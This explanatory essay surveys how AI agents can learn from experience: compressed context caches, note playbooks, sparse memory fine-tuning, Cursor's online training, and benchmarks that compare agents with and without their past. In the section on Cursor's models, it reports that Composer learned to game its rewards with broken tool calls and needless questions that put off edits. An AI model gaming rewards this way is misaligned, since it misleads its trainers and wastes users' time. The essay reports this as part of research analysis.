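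### Compressing the context

If most of the KV cache is redundant, it should be possible to make it smaller. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, do this by training a small cache to replace a long text:

1. A program cuts the text into chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens.
2. With one chunk in its input, the model makes up a question or request about it and then answers. Generic prompts vary the exercise, for example by asking for a summary or a practical use.
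3. The program creates a cache with room for a fixed number of tokens, and fills it with the keys and values of the start of the text.
4. It adjusts the numbers in this cache, which is called a Cartridge, until the model predicts the conversations as well with the cache alone as it did with the chunk. The model's own weights never change.

The training minimises

Σᵢ KL( π(· | c, x before i) ‖ π_Z(· | x before i) )

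where c is the chunk, x the conversation and Z the Cartridge. This is self-distillation again, except that the lesson goes into a separate file.

The made-up conversations turned out to be essential. When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained the cache simply to predict the text, it reproduced the text almost perfectly with 107 times less memory than the full cache, but the model did badly on other kinds of questions. With the conversations, the model answered as well as it did with the whole text in context, and used 38.6 times less memory on average. At that rate, a 128,000-token context for Llama 3 70B would shrink from about 42 gigabytes to 1.1, although the experiments used models with only 3 billion and 8 billion weights. (Eyuboglu and colleagues put the full cache at 84 gigabytes, about twice what 320 KB per token implies.)

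A Cartridge also does little damage to other skills. As its size grew from 0.15 gigabytes to about 1, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 54.7% to 54.3%. With LoRA adapters of similar sizes, it fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. The company can also remove a Cartridge to restore the original model, or load two at once. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained Cartridges separately on two companies' annual reports, and a model using both Cartridges could answer questions that required both reports.

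The research agent could make one Cartridge per project and load those relevant to its current work. The method needs only one copy of the text because it generates a great deal of practice material from it, much as EfficientZero generates imagined games. Training one Cartridge for the 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips, so the method is worth using only for texts the agent will consult often. All the tests used finished documents, and it is unknown whether a Cartridge made from the record of a project would improve the agent's judgment as well as its memory of what happened.

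### Keeping a playbook

An agent that keeps notes has to revise them. If a model rewrites the whole file after each task, it can cut so much that the agent performs worse. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this context collapse in *Agentic Context Engineering*. In their example, an agent was working through AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday applications such as email. After 60 updates, its notes were 18,282 tokens long and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no notes.

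Their own method, ACE, never rewrites the whole file. It keeps a playbook of short, separate entries and gives one model three roles:

1. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context and marks the entries that helped or misled it.
2. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and any feedback, and works out what to learn from it. It can revise its conclusions up to five times.
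3. The Curator turns those conclusions into a few new or corrected entries.
4. An ordinary program, with no language model involved, merges them into the playbook. Each entry has an identification number and two counters, which record how often the Generator found it helpful or harmful.
5. From time to time, the program compares the entries by meaning and deletes duplicates.

After the medical project, the research agent might add the entry "Keep all of a patient's records on the same side of the split." It can write this after one failed project, so this step is very sample-efficient. The counters need much more data. If the Generator marked useless entries as helpful half the time, one in eight would have a perfect record after three uses, so about a dozen entries in a playbook of 100 useless ones would look reliable.

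The quality of the playbook also depends on the feedback. On AppWorld, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 57.2% without access to correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code had worked. On FiNER, a task of labelling terms in financial documents, the agent had neither correct answers nor code to run, and updating the playbook after each question reduced accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. An agent that can't tell good work from bad will write down some false lessons and follow them in every later task. The research agent can't tell whether it has chosen good questions, though it can tell whether its code works.

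ACE needed 357 attempts to build its AppWorld playbook before testing, compared with 1,434 for GEPA, but even 357 projects would take the research agent 14 years. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also lets the agent improve its procedure for taking notes, and reports needing 4.8 times fewer attempts than ACE.

### Why training overwrites old skills

In an ordinary network, every token passes through nearly the same weights, so an update that improves one prediction also changes others. Let g_new be the gradient for the new lesson, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and g_old the gradient for an old skill. A small training step of size η moves the weights against g_new and changes the loss on the old skill by approximately

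−η (g_old · g_new)

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and the old skill gets worse. Over many updates, these changes can add up to catastrophic forgetting.

One remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, as ARROW does with Atari games. Replay works, but the store of old examples grows with the agent's experience, and a company that builds on someone else's model may not have the original data. Another is to penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. LoRA trains far fewer parameters, but its update still affects every token. Self-distillation fine-tuning reduces forgetting by keeping the new model close to the old one.

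Sparse memory fine-tuning changes only weights that the old skills hardly use, where g_old is close to zero. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaces part of one layer with a table of a million memory slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the layer runs four searches in parallel, each finding the 32 slots whose keys best match the token's query. The layer then combines the values of the slots it found.

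A batch of training text still uses thousands of slots, and some of them do general work such as grammar. To find the ones specific to the new lesson, the program gives each slot a score:

(slot's share of all lookups in this batch) × log( (B + 1) / (b + 1) )

B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary web text, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. If a slot receives 5% of the lookups and nine of the 1,000 batches use it, it scores 0.23. A slot that receives 10% of the lookups scores zero if every batch uses it. Search engines use the same formula, known as TF-IDF, to find the words that distinguish one document from others. The program updates only the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them when it teaches a single fact, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

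Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and measured how well it could still answer questions from a separate set, NaturalQuestions. Its score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and only 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The model learned the new facts at least as well with the sparse method as with the other two. When the program updated every slot that a batch had used, instead of only selected ones, the model forgot more and learned no better.

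These losses are relative, and the ordinary model started out weak, scoring about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions. The methods also used different optimisers (the procedures that turn gradients into changes in the weights), but that probably doesn't explain the result, because sparse fine-tuning still forgot less when all the methods used the same optimiser. A more important limitation for sample efficiency is that the program presented each fact in 64 paraphrases. One real example was enough only because a language model could easily restate it, and it is much less clear how to restate a two-week project 64 times.

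The model must also have a memory layer. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added such layers to an existing Qwen model with half a billion weights. Replacing parts of three layers damaged the model, so they first had to retrain it on thousands of general examples. It then forgot less than a fully fine-tuned model, but the fully fine-tuned model also learned less of the new material, so the comparison is hard to interpret. The best rule for choosing slots differed between their two datasets.

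Both studies taught facts, which an agent could also look up in its notes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say they hope to extend the method to skills such as coding, where the right note is hard to retrieve. The method is promising for an agent that needs to remember thousands of details, but there is no evidence yet that it can teach an agent to choose better research questions.

### Cursor's models

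Cursor already updates the weights of two widely used models from what its users do. Tab, the code-completion model, learns from accepted edits. Composer is an agent that carries out longer coding tasks. Cursor says in a post on Composer's training that a full cycle takes about five hours, so it can release several new versions a day. Before each release, it runs tests, including its own CursorBench, to catch any serious decline. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the training data comes from the version being trained. Cursor warns that data from older versions would make it easier to train too far on a flawed objective.

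A post summary on the developer site daily.dev adds that Cursor converts billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards. It reports that with Composer 1.5, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, which suggests that the rewards measure these behaviors. The model also learned to game the rewards by producing broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and asking unnecessary questions to put off edits that users might reject.

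Users' reactions are a noisy signal, and Cursor says it needs large batches to see any progress. Suppose programmers accept 30% of suggestions and a new version of Tab would raise this to 30.1%. Each version needs about 1.7 million requests before the difference exceeds two standard errors. At 400 million requests a day, Tab receives enough for both versions in about 12 minutes, but a programmer who made 500 requests a day would take 18 years to make that many. Cursor can therefore improve its models steadily even though its method learns almost nothing from each request.

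Pooling data from many users doesn't help a team of 20 programmers with an unusual convention. The team's 10,000 requests a day are one in 40,000 of the total, so training will favour what everyone else does. Khurram Javed makes this objection in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview with him and Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argues that someone who wants to teach a model something specific shouldn't have to compete with 100,000 other users over what it learns. He adds that Cursor also relies on a large batch from many users to avoid catastrophic forgetting, but that most uses offer only a single stream of data.

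Another advantage for Cursor is that it can tolerate some forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that the company cares about only one task, software engineering inside Cursor, and wants to devote all of the model's capacity to it. If Composer gets worse at writing poetry, few customers will notice. The research agent has to write code, read papers and understand the judges' objections, so forgetting could do it more harm.

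Jessy Lin, who led the work on sparse memory fine-tuning, has since co-founded Engram, a company that trains a separate model for each team. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, she and her co-founder Dan Biderman describe training small adapters on a team's documents and its conversations with agents. Biderman claims that such a model can answer some questions in 100 tokens that would take a leading model 100,000, because the information is already in its weights and it doesn't have to search for it. He says the hard part is deciding what to put into the weights and what to leave outside, and that facts that change often are difficult to keep in weights. If Engram's approach works, it will be better evidence about learning one workplace than anything Cursor has done, but so far the only account of it is the company's own.

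### Will a long context be enough?

Some researchers expect to avoid these problems by never changing the weights after release. As Patel describes their argument, new employees often need six months to become productive, so a model that could hold six months of work in its context would have the same advantage as an employee with that experience. Models already learn quickly within a session, and new architectures keep extending how much context they can hold.

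Patel objects that the memory needed would keep growing. If the research agent reads and writes 10 million tokens per project, its first dozen projects would total 120 million tokens. At 320 KB per token, they would take up 39 terabytes, the memory of nearly 500 H100 chips, for one agent. But this objection depends on how models store context today. Compression as effective as Cartridges would reduce this to about one terabyte, and some newer designs store much less per token or use a memory of constant size. Patel himself doubts that architecture is the main obstacle to continual learning.

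His other objection is that learning requires compression. He points out that some people with extraordinary recall of random numbers have trouble with abstractions and metaphors. Zhang and colleagues believe that language models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed contexts than with summaries and can pick out what is relevant. Their results support this for playbooks of some thousands of tokens, though they concede that some tasks need only a short instruction. Little can be inferred from either argument about 120 million tokens, because human memory may be a poor guide to a transformer and a good playbook is already a careful selection from a much longer record.

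Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that models might be unable to make open-ended scientific progress over long periods without changes to their weights. A thought experiment makes this plausible. If a language model had been trained only on old texts, most people who wanted useful scientific ideas from it would rather train it on modern science than put 10 million tokens of modern papers in its context. Each new scientific idea builds on others that the researcher has to understand well enough to use without looking them up, and current models are poor at handling many interrelated ideas in their context. However, the context in this thought experiment has to replace a century of learning, while an agent at work starts with modern knowledge and has to add only what it learns on the job.

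Sutton thinks that learning should never stop. In the interview with Javed, he says he finds it strange to credit a model with expertise when "the weights never change". He and Javed start from the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent. An agent's knowledge is therefore always a rough approximation, which it must keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. This is a good reason to keep learning, but an agent can also adjust to a new workplace by revising its notes. Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in context, as long as the weights can change too. His better argument is the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk at all, but over two or three years they can learn to do it by watching their feet, which nobody could teach them with a page of notes.

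Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", though for large language models this is still a prediction. His cure gives every weight its own step size, which the network learns along with everything else. Most step sizes become tiny, so a new example changes only a few weights. A second algorithm, continual backprop, regularly adds new units with random weights, because a network otherwise loses the variety it started with and becomes less able to learn. The first algorithm resembles sparse memory fine-tuning, but Javed says developers would have to train a new model from scratch with these algorithms. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, and hope to have much better methods within a couple of years.

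The research agent doesn't need an answer yet. If the senior researchers write 1,000 words about each project, a year of comments comes to about 33,000 tokens, which the agent can read in full before it starts work. Notes are therefore the sensible default, and the agent doesn't have to search for the right one. The company should consider training the weights when the agent has read a lesson several times and still fails to follow it, and when the company can generate enough practice, as it can for repairing training scripts. For lessons about which questions are worth asking, the company has neither enough practice nor a reliable way to tell whether the training worked.

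## Testing whether an agent has learned from its experience

Suppose the research agent succeeds in 10% of its projects in its first year and 20% in its second. It may have learned from its experience, but the company may also have given it easier questions or moved it to a stronger model. The agent may also have been lucky, since one with a 10% success rate would still get five or more successes in about one year in ten. A high score is also weak evidence of learning, because pretraining may have prepared the agent to do the job well from the first day. To measure learning, the company has to compare the agent with a copy that started with the same abilities but has no experience.

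### Running the same agent with and without its past

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, set out the conditions for such a comparison. As a procedure, it goes like this:

1. Choose a sequence of related tasks that share some structure, such as the layout of a codebase. The instructions must not reveal this structure, and the model must not know it from pretraining.
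2. Check that the agent starts well below the maximum score, so that it has room to improve.
3. Check that the early tasks return something that helps with later ones, such as error messages or scores.
4. Run the agent through the whole sequence and let it keep its context, notes and files (stateful).
5. Run the same agent on the same tasks, but erase everything it has kept before each one (stateless).
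6. Compare the two scores task by task, and repeat the runs, in different orders where possible.

Task difficulty and model ability affect both runs, so the difference between them comes from experience and chance. Joining up problems from an existing benchmark usually won't test learning well, because benchmark designers pick varied, independent problems, which leaves little to carry over from one to the next.

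To compare tasks with different scales, such as poker winnings and forecasting errors, Asawa and colleagues express the difference as a share of the improvement that was possible:

normalized gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

If the maximum score is 1 and an agent scores 0.40 without its experience and 0.55 with it, the gain is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, which means that experience closed a quarter of the gap to the maximum. An agent that improves from 0.90 to 0.925 also has a gain of 0.25, though few users would notice the difference. Near the maximum, chance can also look like learning. If an agent scores 0.95 without its experience, a chance increase of 0.01 counts as a gain of 0.20.

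### Six tasks with something to discover

Asawa and colleagues built six sequences and had two or three experts in each field check that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

| Field | Sequence | What an agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 19 bug fixes in two Python projects | Where the relevant code is and which tests to run |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans of one frequency band | Which transmitters exist, including those now silent |
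| Epidemiology | 20 datasets from five studies of an invented disease | What determines survival, despite each study's biases |
| Databases | 40 questions about one database | How the tables are organised and what is odd about the data |
| Poker | 120 hands against three kinds of opponent | The fixed weaknesses of each opponent |
| Sales | 12 yearly forecasts for a furniture retailer | How demand grows for each product in each city |

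In the database task, the agent answers questions about Amazon products and reviews. The column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries that the agent used, and a wrong answer scores zero. An agent that remembers the structure of the database can answer a later question with one query instead of three.

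After question 20, the database changes. A new column holds the current electronics prices, but the old column remains, so a query that worked before now returns an outdated answer without an error. Another table is renamed and loses some of its rows, while a replacement appears elsewhere. The agent has to notice that part of what it knows is no longer true.

The simplest system in the test keeps the whole history in the model's context. The others are a notepad that the model edits; Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant; the ACE playbook; and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which condense their history as it grows. The table gives the average normalized gain over the six tasks, with 95% confidence intervals, for the three models tested with more than one system.

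| System | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 6.2% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Code or Codex | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 14.6% (no interval) | not tested |
| Mem0 | not tested | 20.2% ± 5.9 | not tested |
| Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 9.4% ± 3.0 |
| ACE | not tested | 8.6% ± 2.5 | not tested |

Even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the available improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. Most comparisons in the table support this, but Mem0 tied with plain context on GPT-5.4, and the notepad may have been slightly better on Gemini 3.1 Pro. ACE cost $62.80 per run, more than three times as much as plain context with the same model, and gained less than half as much.

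The ranking at the top is uncertain. The interval for GPT-5.4's gain with full context runs from 11% to 29%, which includes the gains of all the other leading systems. The real uncertainty is larger, because Asawa and colleagues usually ran each stateful system five times but each stateless one only once. Their margins of error for the gain on each task are the same as those for the stateful score alone, so they don't include random variation in the stateless run.

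A large gain can also come from a poor starting point. On the epidemiology task, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of all 12 combinations of system and model, but also the worst stateful score. Its predictions were less accurate than using the study's average survival for every group of patients. It had done even worse without its experience, so it had a lot of room to improve. The stateful score therefore matters as well as the gain when choosing an agent.

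### Keeping old lessons and learning new ones

Two agents can have the same gain for different reasons. One may adapt quickly to new conditions but lose what it knew before, while the other keeps old lessons but is slow to learn new ones. Stability is the ability to keep useful knowledge, and plasticity is the ability to take in new knowledge. Asawa and colleagues measure the two separately by looking at what happens after conditions change, such as when a new poker opponent arrives. They measure stability as the gain on the first task after a change, when the agent has only its earlier experience to rely on, and plasticity as the gain on the tasks that follow. The normalized gain is the sum of the two, each weighted by its share of the tasks.

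The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable combination, and full context and Claude Code were the most plastic. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full context had almost no stability, so nearly all of their gain came from repeated tasks under the same conditions. These results rest on very few observations. The poker opponent changes four times in 120 hands, so the measure of how well the agent carries its knowledge across those changes is based on only four hands.

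The records of individual runs show more about what goes wrong. In the sales task, one agent scored 0.945, decided it had overestimated demand for a bed in New York, and changed its forecast to five nearly flat years. When it then scored 0.936, it decided it had underestimated demand for the same bed and forecast growth of about 16% a year. The agent should have given several years of sales records more weight than two slightly different scores, but it reacted each time to the latest score.

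### Does a skill library add anything?

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses longer sequences, each with 100 problems from existing benchmarks in one of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, mathematics or office work. After each task, the agent reads the evaluator's feedback and may write or revise a skill, a short document with instructions for a kind of work. The tasks run from easy to hard, and their order also lets earlier skills help with later tasks.

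Three models worked through all five sequences. Experience raised the average score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field, or in 14 counting only tasks where both runs produced a valid answer. Across all tasks, the average rose from 0.44 to 0.51, a normalized gain of about 13%.

Guan and colleagues also ran two of the models in three of the fields with an agent that kept its context and feedback but could not write skills. Scores averaged 0.469 without experience, 0.585 with context alone and 0.582 with the skill library. The library helped when an answer had to match a reference exactly, but context alone did better on most open-ended questions graded with rubrics. The older GPT-4o wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, which suggests it recorded solutions to single tasks without finding the general procedure behind them.

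Some of this learning may be shallow. On healthcare questions that required an exact match, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 32% to 86%, with or without a skill library. The model is unlikely to have learned that much medicine from a hundred tasks, and may mostly have learned how the evaluator wanted the answers written. Learning a client's preferred format is useful at work, but it does not improve the model's medical knowledge.

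### When experience gets in the way

An agent's history can matter as much as its method of remembering. In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks in two different orders, and the ranking of the agents changed. They then built a test around a single probe task, which the agent repeats every 6 to 12 tasks while it works through 100 others. The agent learns only from the other tasks, so practice on the probe can't explain a change in its probe score.

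To choose the other tasks, Yang and colleagues showed three language models one solved task as an example and measured whether the example helped or hurt their performance on another task. In half of the histories, 70% of the tasks were expected to help with the probe, and in the other half, 70% were expected to interfere with it. Eight memory and skill systems, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked through both kinds of history on coding and tool-use tasks.

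Many of the systems did worse than the same model with no memory. In coding, four of the eight scored below it after both kinds of history. AutoSkill, which builds a library of skills, had the best coding average, at 73.9% compared with 70.2% without memory, but it did slightly worse than no memory on the tool tasks. Choosing a memory system by its results on one kind of work is therefore risky.

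The figures for forgetting are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues let each agent warm up on five helpful tasks, test it on the probe, and count any later drop below that score as forgetting. For HippoRAG-v2, a retrieval system, forgetting in coding was 5.3 points after helpful histories and 16.2 after interfering ones. But their other figures imply that the warm-up had raised its score by about 17 points in the runs with interfering histories and not at all in the runs with helpful ones, so it had a much larger gain to lose in the interfering runs. The test also averages rises and falls separately, so random variation alone produces some of each.

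PATH-Bench shows worse results for memory than the other two tests, probably because its problems came from general benchmarks and weren't designed to share a hidden structure. When there is less to learn, irrelevant memories can easily do more harm than good. The earlier tests also favour plain context in one respect, because their histories are short enough to fit in it, while years of full project records would not be.

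In *Continual Learning Exam*, the largest of these tests, agents keep what they have learned through all 120 sets of assignments. The test has no run in which they start afresh, so its scores can't show whether experience helped. The paper acknowledges that this would take a matched comparison with resets.

Its falling pass rates are not evidence of forgetting either, because a single failure ends the set and later assignments have longer checklists. With diagnostic feedback and a second try, the median configuration passed the first of five assignments in 62.5% of the sets and reached the end in only 8.3%. Some of the failures may also be grading errors. To pass, a submission must satisfy every checklist item, about 27 on average, and the model that grades submissions agrees with human graders on 96.9% of items. If all its errors were independent false rejections, a perfect submission would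 pass only 42% of the time. The true figure should be higher, because real errors go in both directions and probably cluster.

### Agents that do research

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks much closer to the research agent's job. Each is a small machine-learning project. The agent gets data and 30 minutes to form ideas, write and run code, and submit as many solutions as it likes. It can check them on development data, but only the evaluator has the final test data. The agent has to choose one solution as its final answer before time runs out.

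The tasks form nine sequences of three to five projects. In one sequence, every project uses the same table of 150 columns, and the answer always depends on three columns from the same group of eight. An agent that has found most of the group can start with those columns in the next project, although it must still work out which three matter. In another sequence, the agent has to find equations that become simple after a change of variables. The first three equations might lead the agent to expect a symmetry that the fourth lacks, which tests whether it checks an old lesson before applying it. Other sequences involve forecasting traffic or electricity use. The datasets have neutral names to stop models from recognising them.

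The stateful agent continues the same session with all its files, while the stateless one starts each project in an empty workspace. Qin and colleagues compare the quality of the first valid solution, the quality of the final one, and how early good solutions appear. The last of these is the average, over the whole 30 minutes, of the best score reached so far:

search score = (1/B) ∫ best score up to time t dt

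where B is the time allowed and the score is zero until the first valid solution. Suppose two agents each find one solution worth 0.8, the first after 6 minutes and the second after 15. Their search scores are 0.64 and 0.40, although they end up with equally good answers.

| Agent's model | Minutes to first valid solution, without and with experience | Search gain, in points | Final gain, in points |
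|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 18.7 → 9.5 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.3 → 7.7 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.1 → 7.7 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.5 → 6.1 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 → 8.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

These gains are differences in points on a 100-point scale, not shares of the possible improvement. All five agents found good solutions sooner with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better ones. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, agents with experience led those without it by an average of 24 points. By the deadline, the agents without experience had narrowed the gap to 1.2 points.

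Most of the advantage came from a faster or better start. When Qin and colleagues measured only how much each agent improved on its own first valid solution, none of the five did better with experience. Part of the advantage may therefore come from knowing how to submit files in the form each project requires, which saves time but doesn't make an agent better at research.

Sonnet's final gain also came mostly from two sequences. It gained 41 points on the equations and 18.5 on the energy forecasts, but an average of only about 1.2 on the other seven sequences. Nearly all the comparisons used a single pair of runs. Qin and colleagues repeated the test three times for GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its search gain varied by up to 7.1 points. They call this variation small, but it is larger than the search gain of either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.4. The large search gains of Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 are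 much more likely to be real.

### What the agents carried over

To find out what the agents had learned, Qin and colleagues kept only short cards on which an agent had recorded its claims, the evidence for them and the conditions under which the claims might fail. In the energy sequence, agents started each project with cards from earlier projects in that sequence, cards from unrelated projects, or no cards.

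Sonnet's final score was 14.7 points higher with the relevant cards than with no cards, and GPT-5.4's was 5.0 points higher. With the irrelevant cards, the gains were 14.9 and 4.8 points. If the cards helped at all, they probably did so by giving general advice about how to run such a project. But each figure comes from only four projects, and an unlucky run without cards would also make both sets of cards look helpful.

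In some cases, relevant experience clearly helped. On its third electricity dataset, Sonnet recognised the structure it had seen in the previous project, reused the code from that project, refitted every part to the new data and dropped a component that no longer worked. Its first solution was better than the final solution from the agent that had started afresh.

On another dataset, Sonnet reached a valid solution in 9 minutes with cards that closely matched the problem, compared with 21 minutes with irrelevant cards. But with the matching cards it settled on the kind of model they recommended, which performed worse than the one it found after exploring more widely with the irrelevant cards.

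Opus 5 applied a sound lesson too rigidly. In the first project of one sequence, it ran a large set of experiments, missed the deadline and submitted nothing. It then wrote itself a rule to produce a valid answer within about three minutes, before any tuning. On a later project it followed the rule and made only two valid submissions, while the agent without the rule made eight and got a better result. Other work on the same computer may have slowed the agent with the rule, so the rule might not account for the whole difference. A better note would have been "submit something early, then use the remaining time to explore."

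Agents also threw away good work. After seven minutes, Kimi K3 found an equation that did fairly well on the hidden test. But it kept adding terms until the equation fit the development data almost perfectly, and it chose a version that did worse on the hidden test than always predicting the average. Its experience had given it a good start, but it judged its own solutions badly. If nobody could verify an agent's work, there would be even less to stop it from making this mistake.

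The benefit also depends on how much time the agent has. In one of the sequences with GPT-5.6 Sol, the gains from experience in final quality and search shrank as the time limit rose from 15 to 60 minutes, while the advantage in the first solution grew. With more time, an agent without experience can work out for itself what the experienced agent already knows.

This helps explain why experience improved results more in some of Asawa and colleagues' tasks than in the research projects. In the sales task, the agent sees one store's records for one year and has to forecast demand in all three cities. It can't recover the other stores' records by working longer, so remembering them makes a better forecast possible. Sonnet 4.6 with full context averaged 0.83 with its experience and 0.43 without. In the research projects, each dataset contained most of what the agent needed. Experience therefore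 seems to improve the final result mainly when it supplies information that the current task doesn't contain, such as judges' objections to earlier work. Otherwise, it seems mainly to save time, as when the research agent remembers a programming trick that it could have rediscovered during a two-week project.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests learning over a shorter span. An agent plays a puzzle game without being told the rules or the goal. It has to work them out by seeing what its actions do, then use them on harder levels of the same game. People can solve all of the games.

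The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a human baseline. As introduced in March, the score for a completed level is

(human actions / agent actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many earns a hundredth. Exploratory moves count too, so the agent can't get a high score by trying everything.

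The best model at the time of release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. Because of the squaring, an agent that finished every level would get this score by taking 14 times as many actions as the baseline, not 200 times as many. An agent that finished very few levels, but did so efficiently, could also get this score. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September on its Standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way.

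On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses OpenAI's own methods of managing the model's context. Both tests used the same weights, so the 37-point difference must come mostly from how the harness handled what the agent had seen and done. The earlier finding that GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels probably refers to this second run, since it would be hard to do that and score only 62.7%.

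In the spring, ARC-AGI-3 was good evidence that models learn slowly from interaction. It no longer supports that claim for small games that respond immediately to every action. Models may still learn slowly through changes to their weights, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test because the agent learns each game in its context. They may also learn slowly on noisier tasks, where the same action can have different results and a wrong belief can go uncorrected for weeks.

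Some of the rise may reflect better prior knowledge. A model trained on many puzzle games will make better first guesses about a new one, and the published score comes without a stateless run that would separate this effect from learning. The comparison with people is not unfair, since they also bring a lifetime of experience with games and objects, but it measures prior knowledge and learning together.

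The speed of the change is also a reason to be careful with the other results. The newest model Asawa and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.7, came out in April, so their best gain of 25.4% may understate what this autumn's models can do.

### Months of work with no clear score

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks that a program can score. The exceptions are the open-ended questions and professional assignments, which a model grades against a list of criteria, but people still decided in advance what a good answer contains. The sequences are also short. The research projects last 30 minutes each and come in sequences of at most five, and Claude Opus 5 worked through all 120 sets of *Continual Learning Exam* in about 59 hours, or half an hour per set.

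The epidemiology task most resembles work that is hard to verify, because the agent never learns how accurate its predictions were. It has to improve by noticing where the studies agree and where their biases differ. Seven of the 12 combinations of system and model did worse with experience than without it, and all of them were far from the best possible score. The missing feedback may be one reason, but the data also contain misleading correlations, so the test doesn't show how much the lack of scores matters. It would be useful to run the same task with and without scores after each study.

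The company could run a stateful and a stateless version of its research agent on the same questions, but comparing them by verdicts alone would take too long. If experience doubled the pass rate from 10% to 20%, the company would need about 200 projects from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. At 25 questions a year, that would take eight years, or longer if some verdicts were mistaken.

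Comparing the two reports on each question would be faster. If the senior researchers don't know which report came from the experienced agent and prefer it 80% of the time, about 20 pairs are enough, which is less than a year of projects. If they prefer it 70% of the time, the company needs nearly 50 pairs. The researchers may prefer a report only because it follows their advice about style, so they should record separately which question was better chosen, which experiments were sounder and which report was better written.

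Between projects, the company could use a probe, as Yang and colleagues do. Every month, the agent would review an old project with a hidden fault that the company already knows about. The company would then erase the review from the agent's memory so that the agent doesn't learn the answer. This would show fairly quickly whether the agent was losing its ability to find such faults.

Even a clear result would come from only one sequence of projects. An agent that had worked on the same 25 projects in a different order might have learned different lessons, and the company would have to run a second agent for a year to find out.
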